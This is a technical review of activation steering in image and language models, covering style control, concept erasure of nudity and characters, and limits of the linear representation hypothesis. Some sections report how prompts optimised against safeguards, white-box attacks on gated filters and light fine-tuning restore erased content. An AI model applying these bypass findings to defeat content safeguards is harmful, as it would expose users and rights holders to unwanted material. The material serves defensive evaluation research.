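In 2022, Kwon and colleagues edited pictures by changing the activations at the core of a U-Net. Their method needed an adjustment to the denoising step, which *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out. With aₜ as the share of the image left at step t, a step computes

next image = √aₜ₋₁ · (estimated clean image) + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · (estimated noise)

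The sampler estimates the clean image by subtracting the estimated noise from the current picture, so changing the noise estimate moves the two terms in opposite directions. For example, when aₜ = 0.64 and aₜ₋₁ = 0.68, steering that raises the noise estimate by 1 at some point lowers the estimated clean image by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The first term then falls by 0.62 while the second rises by 0.57, so the two changes nearly cancel, leaving a net change of about −0.05.

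Kwon and colleagues preserved the edit by using the steered noise estimate in the first term and the original estimate in the second, which makes the change in the example −0.62. They also applied the edit only during the steps that form a picture's high-level content. This timing suits a smile or a change of age, whereas Wu and Summa's late gate suits brushwork and texture. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off for its own style control, where switching the control on later changes the picture less but also weakens the style.

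The core carries most of an image's high-level content, but Haas and colleagues point out that it does not determine everything in the image. It does seem to represent style. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses the core's activations to guide a text-to-image model towards a particular artist's style, and finds that works by different artists form separate clusters in these activations even with considerable noise added.

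### Autoencoder features in newer image models

Newer generators have no U-Net core to steer, but a sparse autoencoder can split their activations into features. Finding the right feature among thousands is difficult, so *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks at what each one responds to. It collects the 64 image patches that activate a feature most, runs them through SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, and averages the outputs. It then runs a user's request, such as "red dress", through SigLIP 2's text encoder and picks the feature whose average output matches the request best.

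Searching for a feature that matches "red dress" may find one for dresses when the user wants redness. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before the search improved results with every autoencoder tested. On SANA-Sprint, a diffusion transformer that can generate an image in one step, the subtraction raised the average gain in matching the request from 0.0218 to 0.0306 points.

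To steer, Xu and colleagues add the chosen feature's vector at every denoising step, but only inside an outline of the object:

h′ = h + ρ · R(t) · u

The vector u has length one, and R(t) is the typical length of the activations at that step. A strength of ρ = 0.15 therefore adds a vector 15 per cent as long as a typical activation, which makes ρ easier to interpret than most steering strengths.

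The experiment tested 1,000 edits to the colour, material, pattern, appearance or state of an object. It compared steering with a new prompt that describes the edited scene, and with the difference between the mean activations for the original and new prompts, taken within the object's outline. In the table, the first number is the gain in the object's match with the request, and the number in brackets is the change outside the object, both in thousandths. The last column gives the best autoencoder for each model.

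| Model | New prompt | Difference of means | Single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 (393) | 38.8 (147) | 33.4 (166) |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 (290) | 29.0 (60) | 22.6 (54) |
| SANA | 39.3 (421) | 34.8 (219) | 30.0 (242) |

Steering a single feature achieved between 62 and 88 per cent of the prompt's gain, much better than autoencoder features did against prompting on AxBench. It also changed the surroundings far less, but this comparison is uneven because only the steering was confined to the outline. An editing tool could confine a new prompt to the same outline. Xu and colleagues also chose the best of ten steering strengths for each picture, using the same SigLIP score that they report, but tried the prompt only once.

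Finding a good strength in advance may be difficult. In one example, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 did not improve the match with "red dress" but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. The edits are also local, so they provide little evidence about applying a style to a whole picture.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered the text encoder instead. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, they trained a sparse autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and found features for attributes such as anime or old age. The steered pictures matched a prompt with the attribute added slightly better than they matched the original prompt, with similarities of 0.228 and 0.216. Unsteered pictures had matched the original prompt at 0.264, so steering also lost some of the original content. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, was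 much harder to steer.

### Asking for the style in words

Wu and Summa did not test the simplest alternative, naming the style in the prompt. Stable Diffusion can already produce Art Nouveau and Impressionist images from a prompt, without further training. But a prompt can't reliably halve the strength of a style. Some of the text-based methods in *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* hardly changed the image even when the guidance was increased.

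In *HyperTransport*, Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) compared writing a percentage of the style into the prompt with adjusting the strength λ of an Activation Transport map. Changing the percentage worked more like switching the style on or off, while changing λ gave intermediate degrees. In separate comparisons between pairs of pictures, people and AI judges both preferred steering to prompting about twice as often as the reverse. The group, which includes developers of Activation Transport, tested only properties of the whole image, such as styles and colour palettes, for which this kind of steering is known to work well.

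Fitting a steering map for each new style usually takes seconds to minutes. To speed this up, Maiorca and colleagues trained a small network on 618 concepts to predict the map from CLIP's representation of a description. On 158 concepts not used in training, the network's maps performed as well as maps fitted individually with LinEAS. It took 0.26 seconds per concept on DMD2, a one-step image model. Because CLIP represents pictures and texts in the same space, the user can supply a reference picture instead of a description, which helps when a style has no name.

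Steering the text encoder is a compromise between the two approaches, since it changes the encoded prompt but not the image network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) computes a difference of means between contrasting texts, such as descriptions of smiling and unsmiling people, and automatically searches for the range of strengths that changes the picture without spoiling it. The paper reports smooth control and recommends the method as a baseline. A simpler version did less well in Ezra and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It changed the rest of the picture very little, but its range was only 0.93, compared with 2.54 for concept sliders. The result may depend on the method of computing the direction and the choice of text encoder.

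## Removing a character, a style or nudity from an image model

A company that has to keep a copyrighted character or nudity out of its image model's output needs more reliable control than a user who wants a little more or less Art Nouveau. The content must be absent almost every time, whatever the user types, and other pictures must stay the same. Researchers call this concept erasure, and developers can attempt it by editing the model's weights or by steering. In recent tests, steering has usually removed more of the unwanted content and changed other pictures less, but it works only while it is being applied.

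### Editing the weights

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide weight edits into two groups. Methods in the first group fine-tune the denoising network until it treats the unwanted words like harmless ones. They look for weights that minimise

‖ new estimate for "Van Gogh" − original estimate for "artist" ‖²

where both estimates are of the noise in the same noisy image. ESD, an early and widely used method, builds its target with guidance, so the network learns to move away from the concept without needing a negative prompt. One version, ESD-x, trains the cross-attention layers, and another, ESD-u, trains the rest.

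Methods in the second group calculate the new weights directly. They take the matrix W₀ that produces the keys or the values in a cross-attention layer and replace it with the W that minimises

‖ W · c_erase − W₀ · c_target ‖²

where c_erase and c_target are the vectors for the unwanted and the harmless text. If these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the edit copies the second column of W₀ over the first, and the network then receives the same keys and values for both. UCE handles several concepts at once and adds terms for concepts that should stay the same. RECE repeats the edit for any text vectors that still bring the concept back, and MACE combines a calculated edit with LoRAs.

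### Subtracting a concept where it appears

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, left the weights alone and steered the outputs of the cross-attention layers, the only place where the prompt enters the networks they worked on. They generated pictures from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a man and a man in baroque style. For each layer and each denoising step, they took the difference of means over all patches of the image and scaled it to length one, which gives a steering vector f. If c is the layer's output at one patch, the rule is

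c′ = c − β · max(f·c, 0) · f

The product f·c measures how far the patch already points towards the concept. With β = 1, the rule is the one RePS uses to suppress a topic in text. Setting β = 2 leaves the patch pointing equally far in the opposite direction.

Without the max, the rule would be linear, (I − βffᵀ)c, and an operator could fold it into the layer's output matrix. But a fixed matrix can't reproduce the max or apply a vector that changes at every denoising step. CASteer is therefore one of the cases where steering does something that a small weight edit can't.

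In one example from SDXL, f·c for the Snoopy direction was high on the patches that became Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog. If this were true of every picture, the rule would never change one without Snoopy.

### What a target shares with its neighbours

*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the gate often fails to distinguish the concept being removed from those being kept. In a test that removed the character Sonic from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and was meant to preserve Snoopy, the gate at its default threshold fired on 65 per cent of Snoopy's activations and missed 21 per cent of Sonic's. Firing does not necessarily do harm, because the rule subtracts little where f·c is small, but here it turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. Presumably the Sonic direction includes some of what makes both characters look like cartoon animals.

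Their remedy needs a list of concepts to keep. They compute a direction for each concept and split f into a part inside the space these directions span and a part outside it. Subtracting the whole inside part from f would protect the kept concepts best, but it can weaken the removal of the target, which is partly made of features it shares with them. So they subtract only a fraction, 1 − o, of the inside part, where o is that part's squared length, and scale the result back to length one.

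Suppose the only kept concept has direction (1, 0) and the target has direction (0.6, 0.8). The shared part is (0.6, 0), so o = 0.36 and the method removes 64 per cent of the shared part. That leaves (0.216, 0.8), or about (0.26, 0.97) when scaled to length one. The table shows how each direction, with β = 1, changes an activation that belongs purely to the kept concept and one that belongs purely to the target.

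| Steering direction | Kept concept, (5, 0) | Target, (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.6, 0.8) | (3.2, −2.4) | (0, 0) |
| Shared part fully removed, (0, 1) | (5, 0) | (3, 0) |
| RASteer, (0.26, 0.97) | (4.7, −1.3) | (1.8, −0.5) |

The original direction erases the target but moves the kept concept by a distance of 3. Fully removing the shared part from it protects the kept concept but leaves much of the target in place. RASteer's result is between these two.

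When the target overlaps more with the kept concepts, the formula removes a smaller fraction of that overlap, so the kept concepts closest to the target get the least protection. Wu and colleagues designed it this way to keep the removal of the target strong.

### Nudity

To test the removal of nudity, Wu and colleagues generated pictures from I2P, a set of 4,703 real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and counted exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector. To see what else had changed, they also generated pictures from the captions of COCO's everyday photographs. The third column of the table excludes armpits, bellies and feet from the count. The fourth gives the CLIP score for how well the pictures generated from COCO captions match those captions, and the last gives the LPIPS distance between these pictures and the unedited model's.

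| Method | Exposed parts | Without armpits, bellies, feet | Fit with caption | Change in everyday pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 612 | 286 | 30.96 | – |
| SAeUron | 372 | 154 | 30.42 | 0.359 |
| UCE | 130 | 63 | 27.79 | 0.618 |
| ESD-u | 113 | 26 | 30.03 | 0.436 |
| MACE | 100 | 28 | 28.83 | 0.474 |
| RECE | 83 | 22 | 30.59 | 0.380 |
| CASteer | 24 | 18 | 30.88 | 0.351 |
| RASteer | 13 | 10 | 30.95 | 0.304 |

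On the full count, both steering methods are far ahead of the weight edits. Much of that lead comes from armpits, bellies and feet, which make up more than half of the original 612 detections and which many people would not call nudity. RASteer reduced the number of bare bellies from 166 to zero. Some of those were probably on people at a beach, so counting them gives a better score to a method that removes too much. On the narrower count, RASteer removed about 97 per cent of the detections and RECE about 92. Detections of male genitalia hardly changed, from 7 in the unedited model's pictures to 5 with RASteer and 9 with RECE, so some of them may be false alarms.

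RASteer's pictures also stayed closest to the originals among the methods in the table. But FID, which compares whole sets of pictures, was similar for RASteer (17.5), CASteer (17.8) and RECE (17.4). The test used only six kept concepts (person, dog, car, pizza, train and bench) and scores on varied captions were still good, which suggests that the list needn't be long.

SAeUron also steers, using a sparse autoencoder to find the features that respond to the target and then switching them off. It did worse than all the weight edits in the table, but Wu and colleagues ran every competing method with its default settings, which may not suit this task. Gaintseva and colleagues object to using autoencoders because they take a lot of training and the developer cannot choose in advance which concepts they will separate.

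### Snoopy and Van Gogh

For characters, Wu and colleagues measured how often CLIP still recognised each one. The table gives the percentages after removing Snoopy alone.

| Method | Snoopy (removed) | Mickey (kept) | SpongeBob (kept) | Pikachu (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| UCE | 82.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| SAeUron | 72.5 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| MACE | 62.9 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 97.9 |
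| RECE | 46.2 | 99.6 | 89.6 | 99.6 |
| ESD-u | 32.1 | 83.3 | 58.8 | 80.4 |
| RASteer | 10.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The weight edits either left Snoopy largely recognisable or damaged the other characters. With CASteer, CLIP recognised Snoopy in 35 to 40 per cent of pictures, depending on whether one, two or three characters had to be removed, and the recognition rate for Mickey fell to 94.6 per cent. With RASteer, CLIP recognised Snoopy in 10.8 to 13.3 per cent of pictures in the same three cases.

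Styles were harder to remove. After the removal of Van Gogh, the classifier still labelled 32.9 per cent of RASteer's pictures and 33.3 per cent of CASteer's as Van Gogh, compared with 37.1 per cent for ESD-x, the best weight edit with a full result available, and 73.3 per cent for UCE. SAeUron barely removed the style, at 98.8 per cent. RASteer's advantage over CASteer was that it changed other styles less. Its Picasso-style pictures had an FID of 79 from the unedited model's, compared with 200 for CASteer's.

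It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the remedy. When Wu and colleagues switched it off in their own code, which should leave plain CASteer, they got 25.4 per cent for Snoopy and 51.7 for Van Gogh. CASteer's official code had given at least 35 and 33.3. Their results were thus roughly 10 points lower for Snoopy and 18 higher for Van Gogh, differences about as large as the effect under study. The fair comparison is within one version. In Wu and colleagues' code, the remedy helps a lot, lowering Snoopy from 25.4 to 10.8 per cent and Van Gogh from 51.7 to 32.9 while also bringing the kept concepts closer to their originals.

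The evidence for removing only a fraction of the shared part is weaker. Removing all of it gave 12.1 per cent for Snoopy, barely worse than the 10.8 from removing a fraction, and 11.2 per cent for Van Gogh, much better than 32.9. Wu and colleagues still prefer the fraction because full removal left the pictures closer to Van Gogh by both CLIP similarity and FID. Since the measures disagree, people ought to have judged the pictures too, but the study used no human raters.

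The strength setting, β, works predictably for characters and styles. As β rose from 1.5 to 4, recognition of the target character fell from 29.5 to 7.9 per cent and recognition of the target style fell from 38.2 to 1.7 per cent, while recognition of the kept styles fell from 99.0 to 93.3 per cent. Nudity detections, however, reached a low of 4 at β = 3 and then rose to 16 at β = 4, so the maximum setting would work less well.

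### Models without separate cross-attention

Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image tokens together, so they have no separate cross-attention layers to steer. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) instead steers Flux's text stream (the prompt's tokens as they pass through the network) after each of the 19 blocks that keep text and image tokens separate. It also steers a summary vector of the prompt that Flux uses throughout.

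They steer the block's output rather than the update the block adds, because replacing only the update misses the difference the concept has already made to the block's input. Suppose a text activation enters a block as 2 without the concept and as 5 with it, and the block adds 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The outputs are then 3 and 8. Replacing only the update turns 2 + 1 into 2 + 3 = 5, which is 3 short of 8. Adding the difference between the outputs gives 3 + 5 = 8. In their tests, steering the output also harmed everyday pictures less than steering the attention step.

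Two gates set the steering strength. One compares the prompt with the concept's name in CLIP's text space and closes if they are unrelated. The other is a linear classifier that uses the activations to detect whether the concept is still present. Both gates matter most when several concepts must be removed at once.

Unmodified Flux.1[schnell], the four-step version, produces 612 detections on I2P. SHIFT reduced them to 105, while the best weight edit left 342, and the scores on everyday captions hardly changed. On Flux.1[dev], which takes 28 steps, SHIFT did only slightly better than the weight edit UCE, reducing 605 detections to 152 compared with UCE's 173. Several of the weight edits were developed for older models and had no recommended settings for Flux, so they may do better with more tuning. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SHIFT reduced 267 detections to 29.

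Steering Flux.1[schnell] to remove Snoopy lowered the CLIP score for the character from 28.0 to 14.4, and the scores for five other subjects by at most 1.3. In tests of style removal, GPT-4o classified 20 per cent of pictures made with SHIFT as being in Van Gogh's style, compared with 23 per cent of those made with UCE. For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, the figures were 30 per cent with SHIFT and 62 per cent with UCE.

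Small details were hard to remove. At the highest strength, about half the pictures that would have shown glasses, a hat or a smile still did, and the rest of the picture had changed considerably. The method steers the whole image and cannot be limited to a face.

Steering only the first two of four denoising steps achieved almost the full effect, and steering only the last two achieved almost none, because by then the text stream has little influence on the picture. A vector measured at the first step worked as well as a separate vector for each step, so Konovalova and colleagues need just one pass through the network per training prompt. They report that preparing a concept takes 8 to 16 minutes, compared with 48 for a fine-tuning method designed for Flux. But each concept takes up 243 megabytes, mostly for the classifiers, while a plain steering vector takes up a few kilobytes.

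### Replacing activations

Subtraction can leave an activation at a value that the network never saw in training. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, overwrite activations instead. They run the model on a prompt with the concept and one without it, and mark the entries in the feed-forward layers that matter in both runs but matter more in the first. During generation they replace the marked entries with stored averages and leave the others alone:

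x′ = M · x_average + (1 − M) · x

Here M is 1 for marked entries and 0 for the rest. If only the second entry is marked, an activation of (2, 7, 1) with a stored average of (3, 4, 2) becomes (2, 4, 1).

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ActErase reduced nudity detections on I2P from 665 to 6. The study also included newer fine-tuning methods than the RASteer comparison did. STEREO left 9 detections and TRCE left 18, compared with 123 for ESD and 182 for UCE. TRCE's pictures matched their captions slightly better than ActErase's (30.93 against 30.42). Steering's large lead over weight edits in other studies is therefore partly due to comparing it with weight edits from 2023 and 2024.

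### Where prompt-level measures fall short

Screening prompts for keywords would miss most of the nudity generated from I2P prompts. Konovalova and colleagues searched the benchmark's 4,703 prompts with a deliberately broad list of 133 patterns and found only 72 that named nudity in any form. They estimate that the other prompts accounted for 544 of the 605 detections on Flux.1[dev], so even a perfect keyword filter would have prevented only about a tenth of them. SHIFT reduced detections by 73 per cent on the prompts that don't name nudity and by 90 per cent on those that do, so its gate also works better when the prompt names nudity.

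Negative prompts have a different weakness. A model can draw something because the text mentions it, as happened with pink elephants in the Activation Transport tests. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two stronger methods of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three published collections of prompts intended to get past safeguards. The unprotected model produced nudity for 92.6 per cent of the prompts. Guidance away from unsafe content, a built-in method related to negative prompting, lowered this only to 82.3 per cent. SAFREE, which edits the encoded prompt before the image model receives it, lowered it to 55.6 per cent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SAFREE lowered the rate from 42.8 to 25.1 per cent.

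Checking the finished picture with a classifier doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded, although Farashah and colleagues note that people have bypassed these filters too. The studies of steering don't compare it with such a filter, which would be the obvious alternative for a company that runs its own service.

### Prompts meant to defeat the safeguard

The early weight edits were only moderately robust on the same three collections. Attacks succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time against UCE and 32.6 per cent against ESD. TEA, the method introduced in the paper, fine-tunes only the text encoder until a second network can no longer distinguish unwanted prompts from harmless versions of them. Training takes five seconds, and it lowered the attack success rate to 1.1 per cent on the older model and 7.5 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Two other methods that retrain the text encoder were about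 as robust as TEA on the older model.

Sun and colleagues found average success rates across seven sets of prompts of 0.6 per cent against ActErase, 1.3 per cent against both STEREO and TRCE, and 69 per cent against UCE. They report an average of 59 per cent for ESD, but their seven figures for it average 51. The other study found a rate of 43 per cent for UCE, which shows how much these rates depend on the choice of prompts and detector settings.

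So evidence from one method suggests that steering can be as robust as the best weight edits. Konovalova and colleagues did not test SHIFT against prompts optimised to defeat it. But when prompts described Snoopy without naming him, as in "Charlie Brown's dog", SHIFT still reduced the match with the character from 24.6 to 17.0.

GLoCE adds a gated low-rank module to the denoising network for each unwanted concept, and works much like steering with a sensing vector. Its results are a reason for caution about gates. Attackers without access to the model succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time on average. In a test that gave the attacker full access, the rate was 38 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for TEA. A gate opens only for certain activations, so an attacker can look for inputs that produce the concept without opening it. This weakness matters mainly for models that people can download, where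 an attacker could more easily run the model without the steering.

### After the model is released

Every copy of an edited model includes the weight edit, but the edit may not last through further fine-tuning. People who download an image model often fine-tune it on a few photographs of their own. In *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the edited models for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog, which was unrelated to the removed concepts. The table shows how often, in per cent, ordinary prompts produced the removed concept before and after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a common method for teaching a model a new subject.

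| Method | Gun, before | Gun, after | Nudity, before | Nudity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 44 | 50 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 28 | 54 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 2 | 30 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Co-Erasing, which learns from images as well as text, seemed to remove nudity almost completely when it was released, but it lost much of its effect after fine-tuning that a hobbyist could do in an afternoon. Prompts optimised to recover nudity succeeded 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 77 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning with a LoRA had a similar effect. Van Gogh's style came back less, rising from 2 to 8 per cent with ESD and not at all with UCE. Most of the rates are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests that many of the tests used about 50 prompts, so the small differences may reflect only one or two pictures.

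ResAlign and SHACE are designed so that the removal survives later fine-tuning. Li and colleagues based SHACE, their own method, on the observation that some attention heads barely change during fine-tuning. They leave the 30 most stable heads untouched and make the edit elsewhere. After fine-tuning, the rate for guns rose to 6 per cent with this precaution and from 0 to 34 per cent without it. But protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, held the rate to 4 per cent, so the stability of the protected heads does not seem to fully explain why the edit lasts. Choosing the stable heads did help against optimised prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods can stop somebody who fine-tunes the model on pictures of the removed concept.

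Steering leaves the concept in the weights, so a downloaded copy without the steering code is unprotected, and Konovalova and colleagues recommend SHIFT only for models that a provider hosts. Outsiders can't fine-tune the protection away on a hosted model, and the provider can block another character after a complaint, or unblock one, without changing the model.

A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model would still need to know whether the old steering vectors work on the new weights. The closest evidence comes from the two versions of Flux, whose weights differ because one was compressed to work in fewer steps. Vectors computed on Flux.1[schnell] left 156 detections on Flux.1[dev], compared with 152 for vectors computed on Flux.1[dev] itself. This result is encouraging, but fine-tuning could change the weights in ways that compression does not.

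## One vector that produces four behaviours

Most steering methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a direction in a model's activation space stands for a concept. If it holds, a longer vector should give more of the concept, and the sum of two vectors should give both concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives two counterexamples. One is a steering vector that makes a model perform a different task at each of four strengths. The other is a pair of vectors that each produce one task alone but an unrelated third task when added together.

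### What the hypothesis claims

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, formally defined the idea using counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept. Ostermann and colleagues explain that the theory gives two definitions of a concept's direction, one related to detecting the concept with a linear classifier and the other to steering. A direction can be good for detection but poor for steering, as the difference of means was on AxBench.

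Hewitt tested two more specific claims, which Chris Olah of Anthropic had described in July 2024. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that the length of a vector represents how strongly the concept is present, or the model's confidence that it is. Suppose the vector for Monday is (2, 0) and the one for informal style is (0, 3). The model should then represent an informal text about Monday as (2, 3), and might represent one that is only possibly about Monday as (1, 3).

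People who accept the hypothesis disagree about how far it extends. Smith's 2024 essay *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* questions the strong form, in which every feature of a model is a direction. The weak form is the claim that at least some features are directions.

### The two experiments

Hewitt used common language models and four ordinary steering goals, one of which was negative sentiment. The model received a request such as "Write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop", and another model judged whether the answer was negative. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but replaced it because ordinary answers already tend to be a little positive.

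The vectors came from gradient descent, with an objective that makes example answers more probable and adds a penalty based on KL divergence. This is a measure of how far one set of probabilities, p, departs from another, q:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

If an unsteered model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each and steering changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. The divergence is zero when the probabilities stay the same. Penalizing it usually limits how much a vector changes the model's output beyond what the task requires.

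In the first experiment, Hewitt found one direction v₁ and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢv₁ steers the model towards task i and not towards the other three. This selectivity makes the result surprising. A vector that produced a bit of all four tasks at every strength would fit the hypothesis well, since it could be the sum of four ordinary vectors. In the second experiment, v₁ produced one task, v₂ produced another, and v₁ + v₂ produced only a third task.

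### How length can change the behaviour

A few artificial neurons are enough to reproduce both results. Let x be the distance that steering has pushed an activation along some direction, and suppose a later layer computes

A = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and A determines how strongly the output shows one behaviour. At x = 1, A is 1. At x = 2 it is 2 − 2 = 0, and at x = 3 it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. The behaviour therefore appears around a strength of 1 and vanishes at higher strengths. Moving every term along by 2 gives a different behaviour that peaks at 3:

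B = ReLU(x − 2) − 2 · ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(x − 4)

The vector produces behaviour A at strength 1, neither behaviour at 2, and behaviour B at 3. Two more sums of this kind would let a single direction produce four behaviours.

Addition can fail in much the same way. Suppose an activation (x, y) starts at (0, 0), the steering vectors are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and the layer computes A = ReLU(x − y), B = ReLU(y − x) and C = ReLU(x + y − 1). Adding v₁ alone raises only A to 1, and adding v₂ alone raises only B to 1. Adding both gives (1, 1), where C is 1 and A and B are zero.

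These neurons were chosen to give the desired result, whereas Hewitt chose the vector to suit an existing model. A steering vector has thousands of entries, which is presumably enough freedom for training to find a line through a suitable region for each task.

This can happen even though an added vector stays in the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, another of Hewitt's notes, points out that the later layers respond to the vector by changing what they add to the stream. Their feed-forward networks and the normalisation are nonlinear.

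Normalisation alone makes the effect of a steering vector depend on its length. Suppose a layer rescales each activation to length one. An activation of (3, 4) becomes (0.60, 0.80). Adding 3 × (1, 0) gives (6, 4), which becomes (0.83, 0.55). Adding ten times as much gives (33, 4), which becomes (0.99, 0.12). The steering vector adds nothing to the second number, but rescaling shrinks it to less than a sixth of its unsteered value. Strong steering can therefore make everything else the next layer receives negligible.

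In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a single entry in the output of an attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat. As they raised the strength from 10 to 100,000, the next-token probabilities settled towards a fixed pattern, which differed between the two entries they compared. They conclude that each entry controls its own set of output tokens. Normalisation would explain why the rest of the input stops mattering.

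### What follows for a strength setting

An operator cannot predict what a vector will do at a strength of 4 from tests at 1 and 2. Bas and Novak had already found that a behaviour can peak and then fade as the strength rises, but in their experiment the text also became incoherent, so an operator would have detected the problem with a coherence score. A vector like Hewitt's instead moves the model to a different task, and an operator who measured only the target behaviour and coherence might not notice.

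Successful steering is also weak evidence of what a vector represents. Somebody who tried Hewitt's vector only at the strength that produces negative sentiment would reasonably label it "negative sentiment", but that label would be accurate only at that strength. Hewitt therefore advises researchers to expect complicated effects from any intervention and to focus on thorough evaluation.

### Whether a trained vector is a fair test

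One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to break the hypothesis. A difference of means is computed from the model's activations on real text, so it may follow directions the model normally uses, whereas gradient descent can choose any direction, including ones ordinary text never activates.

Hewitt anticipated this objection and disagrees. Hewitt argues that trained vectors steer better and cause less unwanted change, and that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist.

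Trained vectors beat the difference of means by a wide margin in AxBench, which supports the point about performance. But a vector can steer well without resembling anything the model does by itself. The experiments prove that vectors with several unrelated effects exist, which is enough to refute the strong form of the hypothesis, at least for anyone who accepts that such a vector stands for a feature. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. The experiments don't show how common vectors with several effects are among those computed from examples. To find out, an experimenter could apply a few hundred difference-of-means vectors, each at many strengths, and have a judge look for unintended behaviours.

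There is evidence that the directions a model itself uses rarely mix unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a feed-forward neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they examined. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the name "John" in text about both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In their companion article, Shone and Dunlap steered with the neurons' output vectors, which required no training and worked about as well as trained methods.

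Several experiments have also found that effects change steadily with steering strength. In Wu and Summa's work, artistic styles grew stronger with every increase in strength, and Bigelow and colleagues could predict a model's answers at strengths they had not used to fit their formula. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that its method can steer numerical attributes, such as the score in a product review. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which is about models that control robots, reports a cleaner result. Strengths of 0, 4 and 8 moved the controlled quantity by 0.000, 0.134 and 0.255, in two nearly equal steps. But this was a numerical check on a system built to have an exact linear representation. It confirmed the theory's prediction but did not test whether trained networks meet the theory's conditions.

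### Representations that follow a curve

Some networks learn representations that don't fit the hypothesis without anyone training a vector to produce a counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, much as the digit 3 stands for different amounts in 300 and in 30. A vector's length therefore determines which position it refers to, not how intense a concept is. Hewitt wanted an example from ordinary language models because recurrent networks differ from the transformers in today's chatbots.

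In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models have circular representations of concepts that repeat, such as the days of the week. When they moved a model's activation around the circle, the model's output changed predictably, so the model uses the circle.

A straight steering vector is a poor fit for concepts arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where there is no day. The route along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that steering along the curve moves the output smoothly from the source to the target. The paper suggests that straight steering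 can make text incoherent because it matches the target's average but doesn't control other properties of the output distribution, such as its spread.

Circular representations challenge the hypothesis less than Hewitt's vectors do. A linear readout can still recover a position on a circle from two numbers, and an operator who knows the shape can steer along it. With Hewitt's vectors, an operator has no similar way to predict the effect of an untested strength.

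### Adding several vectors together

The usual way to steer towards several behaviours is to add up their vectors, each with its own strength:

v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

*ORBIT* (2026) shows why this is unstable, using measurements from one layer of a model. The vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone had 0.46. If all the vectors have length one, adding the concise and expert vectors gives each tone 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 times its intended push, and adding the casual and empathetic vectors gives each tone 1.46 times.

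Unequal vector lengths make the problem worse, and *ORBIT* found that they varied a lot between traits and layers. If the expert vector were three times as long as the concise one, the push towards concision would be 1 + 3 × (−0.45) = −0.35. The combined vector would make the model less concise, even though the operator had asked for more concision.

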